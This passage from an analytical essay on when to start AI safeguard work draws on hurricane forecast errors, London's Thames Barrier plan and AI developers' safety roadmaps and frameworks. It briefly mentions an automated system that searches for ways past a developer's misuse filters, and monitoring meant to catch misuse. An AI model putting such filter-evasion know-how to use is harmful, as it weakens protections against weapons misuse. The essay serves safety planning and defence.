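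Later discussion has moved somewhat towards starting work earlier. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. Ord still favours a balanced portfolio because he thinks the range of possible dates is wide, but he agreed in a 2026 interview, summarised by Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists common mistakes, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

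### Hurricane evacuation, where forecasters measure the error

Officials who order hurricane evacuations face the same choice. The US National Hurricane Center measures how accurate their information is at each lead time by comparing every forecast of a storm's position with where the storm went. The table gives the average error in nautical miles for Atlantic storms, from the National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors* and Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*.

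| Hours ahead | 1990–99 | 2020–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 20.1 |
| 24 | 88.4 | 34.3 | 32.6 |
| 36 | 126.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| 48 | 164.2 | 58.7 | 53.4 |
| 72 | 245.5 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| 96 | – | 128.7 | 110.5 |
| 120 | – | 185.4 | 162.0 |

The error in storm-track forecasts grows with lead time, and it grows faster at longer lead times. In 2020–24, doubling the lead time from 12 hours to 24 multiplied the error by 1.5, close to the square-root pattern. Doubling it from 48 hours to 96 multiplied the error by 2.2, slightly more than in proportion. Even at zero hours the error was 7 nautical miles, partly because the storm's position is uncertain and partly because forecasters smooth the final record of its track. Three-day forecasts are now about as accurate as one-day forecasts were in the 1990s.

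The lead time is the time it takes to clear the area. Plan Hillsborough's *Evacuation Route Study* (2022) projects that residents of Hillsborough County, Florida, would need 24 hours to leave ahead of a Category 3 hurricane. In 2020–24, the average track error was 62% smaller at 24 hours than at 72, but an official who waited until 24 hours would have no margin if the storm sped up. The National Hurricane Center issues hurricane warnings 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds, which leaves Hillsborough 12 hours to spare.

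The National Hurricane Center's *Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force Winds Graphics* give the public something close to the start rule. One map shows the "earliest reasonable" arrival time, before which the winds have at most a 10% chance of starting, and the center advises people with a low tolerance for risk to finish preparing by then. Another shows the "most likely" time, and the winds are equally likely to arrive before or after it. If the harm from being late rises steadily with each hour, a 10% limit implies that finishing an hour late is nine times as bad as finishing an hour early, and a 50% limit implies that the two are equally bad.

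Keeping misses rare means accepting many false alarms. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) simulated storms from historical tracks and found that officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. At 76%, there are about three unnecessary evacuations for every necessary one, so the policy is better than never evacuating only if a strike on an unevacuated city does more harm than about four evacuations.

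Shortening the lead time reduces this waste, as it does for safeguards. Regnier estimated that cutting it from 72 hours to 48 for major population centres would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The saving per hour is less certain. In the model that Regnier and Harr used, which was based only on past storms, false alarms hardly fell until the lead time was below about 40 hours. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) used the center's real forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that for some regions with lead times of 48 to 72 hours, each six-hour cut can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%. The later result deserves more weight, since officials act on real forecasts. In Hillsborough, planners tested three ways to shorten the evacuation, and the only one that worked was getting people to respond to the order sooner. A safeguard team might gain time in a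 similar way, by approving the project faster.

The cost ratio is uncertain even for hurricanes. Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* that there was little evidence on what evacuations cost, and used millions of mobile phone records to estimate it. AI developers have had only a few capability thresholds to learn from, compared with decades of storms for hurricane officials.

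Early AI safeguards differ from hurricane evacuations in two important ways. If a hurricane turns away, the evacuation was unnecessary, but an AI threshold that comes late will probably still come, so an early safeguard keeps most of its value. Regnier's 76% therefore doesn't measure how much early safeguard work is wasted. A developer can also hold back its own model, while evacuation planners can't slow a storm.

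Other differences make the AI planner's position worse. The error table for 2020–24 uses 1,824 forecasts at 12 hours and 531 at 120 hours, and the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* explains that the center uses five years of errors because single years vary too much. The AI record contains a few dozen forecasts, many of them moved by the same model releases. Forecasters know where a hurricane is to within a few miles, while experts disagreed by months about whether Anthropic's models had doubled the pace of progress. The physics of storms also doesn't change from year to year, but AI developers are trying to change how fast their models improve.

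## Giving each part of the safeguard work its own start date

A safeguard consists of several pieces of work, and a planner can start some of them years before others. Some pieces take much longer than the rest. Some help against almost any threat, while others have to fit one threat closely. A planner who treats them all as one job has to start the quick, specific work as early as the slowest work.

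### Three parts with different lead times

Suppose a safeguard has three parts that teams can build at the same time. It takes 24 months to harden the company's computers and buildings so that a well-funded thief can't copy the model. It takes 12 months to build a system that monitors how customers use the model and investigates suspicious accounts, and 3 months to train filters that recognise requests for help with one particular weapon. The threshold is forecast to be 36 months away. As in the start-rule examples, a 12-month forecast has a typical error of 4 months, and each part has a 5% chance of a miss.

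| Part | Lead time | Latest safe start, square-root growth | Latest safe start, linear growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 24 months | 35.3 months before the central date (month 0.7) | 53.1 months before (17 months ago) |
| Monitoring | 12 months | 20.6 months before (month 15.4) | 26.6 months before (month 9.4) |
| Filters | 3 months | 8.6 months before (month 27.4) | 6.6 months before (month 29.4) |

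Security work has to begin now, whichever way the error grows. Monitoring can wait between 9 and 15 months, and the filters can wait more than two years. If the planner began everything in month 0.7, the filters would be ready before month 4, built for models that few people will still be using in month 36.

The filters' start date depends heavily on how well the planner can measure current models. Under square-root growth, an error floor of 4 months moves the filters' start from 8.6 to 12.4 months before the central date, while the security start moves by only 2 months.

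The parts also differ in how much an early start wastes. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky writes that many threats call for similar measures, such as strong security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He thinks such measures would probably help even against risks that nobody has thought of yet. Filters for one weapon don't have this wider use. The cost-ratio rule can account for the difference. If an early month of security wastes half as much as the 5% figure assumes, the best miss probability falls to 2.6% and the start moves to 37.9 months before the central date. If an early month of filters wastes twice as much, because the team has to keep rebuilding them, the best miss probability rises to 9.5% and the start moves to 7.0 months before that date.

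If the safeguard needs all three parts to be ready, splitting the work so that each part has a 5% risk of being late makes the overall risk more than 5%. The total is less than 15% because when the capability arrives before one part is finished, the others are often unfinished too. When the forecast error comes only from independent monthly surprises, the chance that at least one part is late is roughly 11%. Cutting each part's risk to 2% brings the total back to about 5%, but the parts must then start 38.8, 23.5 and 10.8 months before the central date. Under that stricter rule, security work should have started almost three months ago.

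The split also fails if the parts depend on each other. Suppose the monitoring system can only run on the hardened computers, and the filters can only run inside the monitoring system. The three parts must then be done in order, as one 39-month job that has to start at least 52.8 months before the central date. A planner who can remove these dependencies, for instance by building the monitoring system on ordinary computers and moving it later, gains about 17 months.

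### Triggers

A *trigger* is an observable level of ability that starts the next stage of work when a model reaches it. It must be far enough below the threshold to leave time for the stage and its margin. In the running example, scores rise 2 points a month towards a threshold of 100. Monitoring needs 20.6 months, during which scores rise about 41 points, so its trigger should be 59. The trigger for the filters should be 83, and the one for security should be 29, one point above today's best score of 28.

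Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls the threshold itself a "tripwire." In his example, a model crosses it if its advice could give someone a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps six months and $50,000, and no relevant expertise. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If it can't meet both conditions, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

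The developer needs security in place as soon as training produces the model, but it needs filters only when customers get access. If customers normally get access three months after training ends, work on the filters can start three months after work on security.

In a follow-up paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six future capabilities that could deserve this kind of advance preparation.

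Nobody can run the real experiment, which would involve making a weapon, so the Carnegie Endowment essay describes simpler substitutes. Researchers can have volunteers attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, have a human expert play the part of a future model and record where volunteers need the most help, or ask the model questions about biology. The simple tests are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold. A developer can leave a "buffer" by acting when tests suggest that the ability is near, before any test shows that a model has it. A planner could use a simple test to decide when to start a laboratory study, but these studies take months, and the lead time should include those months.

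A trigger and a calendar date lead to different start times when progress is faster or slower than forecast. The next table shows this for the 12-month monitoring job. One planner starts in month 15.5 regardless of progress, and the other starts when a model scores 59, which will also happen in month 15.5 if the trend holds.

| What happens | Threshold arrives | Calendar start | Trigger at 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
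| Progress stays on trend | month 36 | ready 8.5 months early | ready 8.5 months early |
| One model adds 20 points in month 6, then the old pace resumes | month 26 | 1.5 months late | 8 months early |
| The pace doubles today to 4 points a month | month 18 | 9.5 months late | 1.8 months late |
| The pace halves today to 1 point a month | month 72 | 44.5 months early | 29 months early |

The trigger works well when scores jump, because the jump itself sets it off. It works less well when the rate of progress changes, because 41 points take 20.6 months only at the old rate. At 4 points a month, the trigger should have been set at about 18, a score models had already passed. A planner can recalculate the level as the slope changes, but in this example a doubling of the slope takes about 9 months to stand out from the noise, and scores reach the trigger at 59 before then.

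The record score also rises in steps. With a new record every three months, each one adds about 6 points on average, so a single release can take the record from just below the trigger to well above it. Setting the trigger about 6 points lower, at 53, allows for that.

### When the warning sign doesn't come first

Barnett and Thiergart's doubt about early warnings applies to every trigger, because the ability that was supposed to appear first may appear together with the dangerous one, or after it. The risk is smaller if the trigger is a necessary step of the dangerous task, such as diagnosing why a virus culture failed. No model can do the whole task without passing that test, though a model could still gain both abilities at once. If the trigger only tends to accompany the dangerous ability, as a score on biology questions may, a model could gain that ability without setting off the trigger.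 Karnofsky adds that a model may seem to lack an ability until someone prompts it better or gives it more tools. Until then, its test scores are too low, and the trigger goes off late.

In June 2022, a single result raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50.3%. Triggers set at 20% and 35% for a threshold of 50% would have given no advance warning, because all three levels were passed on the same day.

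OpenAI's cyber levels gave more warning, with about six months between "High" and a possible "Critical". In the example, six months is enough to build the filters with three months to spare, but it is only half the time needed for monitoring and a quarter of the time needed for security. This suggests using triggers to start short jobs and forecasts to start long ones, because a trigger early enough for a 24-month job would be so far below the threshold that reaching it would do little to help predict when the threshold will arrive.

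### The Thames Estuary plan

London's plan for its tidal flood defences has worked this way since 2012, though on a much longer timescale. The threat is that rising seas will bring storm tides too high for the walls and the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks indicators of change every five years and updates the whole plan every ten.

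The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes, and how many people and buildings the defences protect. The agency brings the deadlines forward if the sea rises faster than expected, and can push them back if it rises more slowly. It doesn't propose to change how high it will raise the defences. This is the same as fixing a capability threshold and letting the forecast arrival date move.

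The Environment Agency works back from each deadline, allowing for the time construction needs. It expects the existing Thames Barrier to stop giving the required protection against storm tides in 2070. According to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, detailed design and building take many years, so it has to choose among seven options by 2040, including upgrading the barrier and building a new one further downstream. Four of the options have very similar costs and benefits, and choosing now would gain little. Meanwhile, the agency intends to secure land rights for all the options, because demand for land is high and planning is slow, so this work has to start early whichever option is chosen.

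The 2023 update changed several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out:

- The deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050.
- The deadline for choosing the barrier's future moved from 2050 to 2040, although the chosen option still has to work by 2070.
- The time allowed for planning the downstream upgrades rose from 5 years to between 10 and 15, with the deadline still at 2040.

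Only the upstream change came from a new forecast of the threat, in which the agency adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting level for ordinary spring tides. The other two changes came from longer estimates of the lead time. The agency now allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, up from 20, to leave room for planning and approval. Downstream, planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030, whereas a 5-year allowance would have let it begin in 2035. Safeguard planners pay most attention to the capability forecast, but in this case revised lead times moved at least as many dates as the revised forecast.

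Re-measurement mattered too, as it did for METR's time horizons. Downstream, a higher projection of sea-level rise moved the date earlier, while a corrected, lower baseline for storm tides moved it later. The Environment Agency noted that a new baseline can change a deadline even when the projected rate of rise stays the same.

The barrier's yearly closure count is a noisy indicator. The agency wants the average to be no more than 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. It closed the barrier 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but most years since 1982 had no more than 5 closures, and by 2020 the yearly count showed no statistically significant increase. One stormy winter would have triggered a rule to start construction after any year with 50 closures. The agency instead uses the projected height of spring tides, which rises more steadily, to predict when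 the average will reach 50.

The plan also depends on better forecasting. The agency decides on each closure using a tide prediction, and uncertain predictions lead to precautionary closures. It was already predicting almost all high tides to within 0.2 metres, but it needs that accuracy for all of them by 2040. Otherwise it may have to raise the upstream walls sooner.

The barrier's replacement date may soon change. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing an August report in the *Financial Times*, writes that senior agency officials told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the agency is using its gates more often than it had expected. The engineering institution IET cites the same report for a cost of at least £20 billion. If the work needs 30 years, the choice of option falls due between 2020 and 2030, and the deadline for a replacement in the early 2050s has already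 passed. This is a press account of advice to ministers, and the plan may not follow it. The Environment Agency has finished another round of monitoring and added a summary to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) collection on 6 August 2026. The plan is fully updated every ten years, so the next full update is due in the early 2030s.

So even a careful adaptive plan can run short of time, and AI planners have less time to work with. The agency checks its indicators every five years, or six times during its 30-year lead time. Six checks during the lead time of a 12-month safeguard would mean one every two months, a little more often than new record-setting models appear. A single model can also add a year of progress at once, whereas the sea rises without large jumps.

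### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, most with a calendar date. The company wants the dates to act as a "forcing function" that makes departments coordinate. Its archive, *Previous goals*, lists the goals that the company has finished, changed or dropped. The company also said how confident it was of success for many of these archived goals.

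| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | finished 29 March; the company then set no follow-up goal |
| Choose long-shot ("moonshot") security projects | 1 April 2026 | done by 2 April |
| Inventory and cost estimate for working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | moved to 30 September, then completed |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | done by 8 July |
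| Prototype that ties a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | completed |
| Systematic checks against Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | reworded in July, retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for ways around the company's filters | 1 January 2027 | completed 6 October 2026 |

The last of these finished 12 weeks early, although Anthropic had claimed only "moderate confidence" and called it a research problem. Anthropic's automated system had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the filters. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 generations of filters, taking one or two days for each. Anthropic set the test and judged the result itself.

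The inventory was four and a half months late. Ten days before it was due, Anthropic moved its people to a wider programme of security improvements, which it judged would do more for safety. A job planned for six weeks therefore took six months, even though the company didn't describe it as harder than expected. A planner who estimates lead time from the work alone, ignoring what else the team may have to do, will make the same mistake. When it announced the delay, Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". The lead time for that work may have been longer than the time remaining. By October the company had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolated ones soon, though it had put aside the physical security controls.

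The Constitution goal ended differently. Anthropic had been highly confident about some parts and moderately confident about others. It tried a new oversight process for training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It also conceded that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic labeled the whole goal "retired", although one part had turned out to be unnecessary and another had fallen short.

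These seven outcomes are too few to show whether Anthropic's confidence is well judged. They also come with phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of percentages, so no run of successes or failures could prove the phrases wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz makes the stronger complaint that the items are "public goals" and not commitments. Anthropic does say it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't carry them out.

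In the roadmap, Anthropic also thought it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. It expected to have met most of its goals by then. But the broad security programme, the kind of work with the longest lead time, has a target date of 1 July 2027, several months after the earliest date in that forecast. Projects to investigate attacks automatically and to monitor the company's own AI development are due on 1 January.

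These dates don't change with the forecast unless someone edits the page. None of the twelve entries added to the roadmap's log between April and October 2026 changed a target because Anthropic had revised its view of when a capability would arrive. When the company declared on 10 November that its threshold for the pace of AI progress had been met, the target dates for all five open goals were still in the future.

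One part of Anthropic's roadmap takes effect if the company determines that a model could significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic will then apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share policy recommendations for detecting them early. Waiting for that determination is reasonable for the protections, since most of them exist and extending them may take little time. It's less reasonable for the recommendations, because governments can't start acting on them until they're shared, and Anthropic doesn't control how long governments then take.

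### The EU Code and the other developers

Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice tie mitigations to tiers of risk, which work somewhat like triggers, and estimate when they will reach the next tier. A provider that also estimates the lead time for each mitigation can apply the start rule. For example, if it sees a 5% chance of reaching the next tier within 14 months, a 12-month mitigation has to start within two months, whatever the provider's central estimate is.

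The duty covers only the next tier. A mitigation that takes 24 months and becomes necessary two tiers up has no published forecast until a model reaches the tier in between. If the tiers are as close together as OpenAI's High and Critical levels were in cybersecurity, that forecast comes 18 months after the work should have started. A provider planning with these estimates should therefore make one for every tier that requires a mitigation with a long lead time. Yearly reassessment is also slow for planning, because a 12-month job could start and finish between two reassessments.

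OpenAI's and Google's current frameworks rely more on triggers. OpenAI's "can't rule out" rule takes effect slightly before a capability is proven, and Google's alert thresholds are meant to give only enough warning to last until the next full assessment. Neither warning time depends on how long the safeguards take to build, so if progress speeds up, both warning times shrink while the work takes as long as before.

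An earlier version of OpenAI's framework went further on security. As Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay quotes it, the company would harden its security if a model reached the High level or was "forecasted to reach" it, and would finish by the time the model got there. Under that wording, the company could start security work, the slowest part, based on a forecast, and start the rest based on test results.
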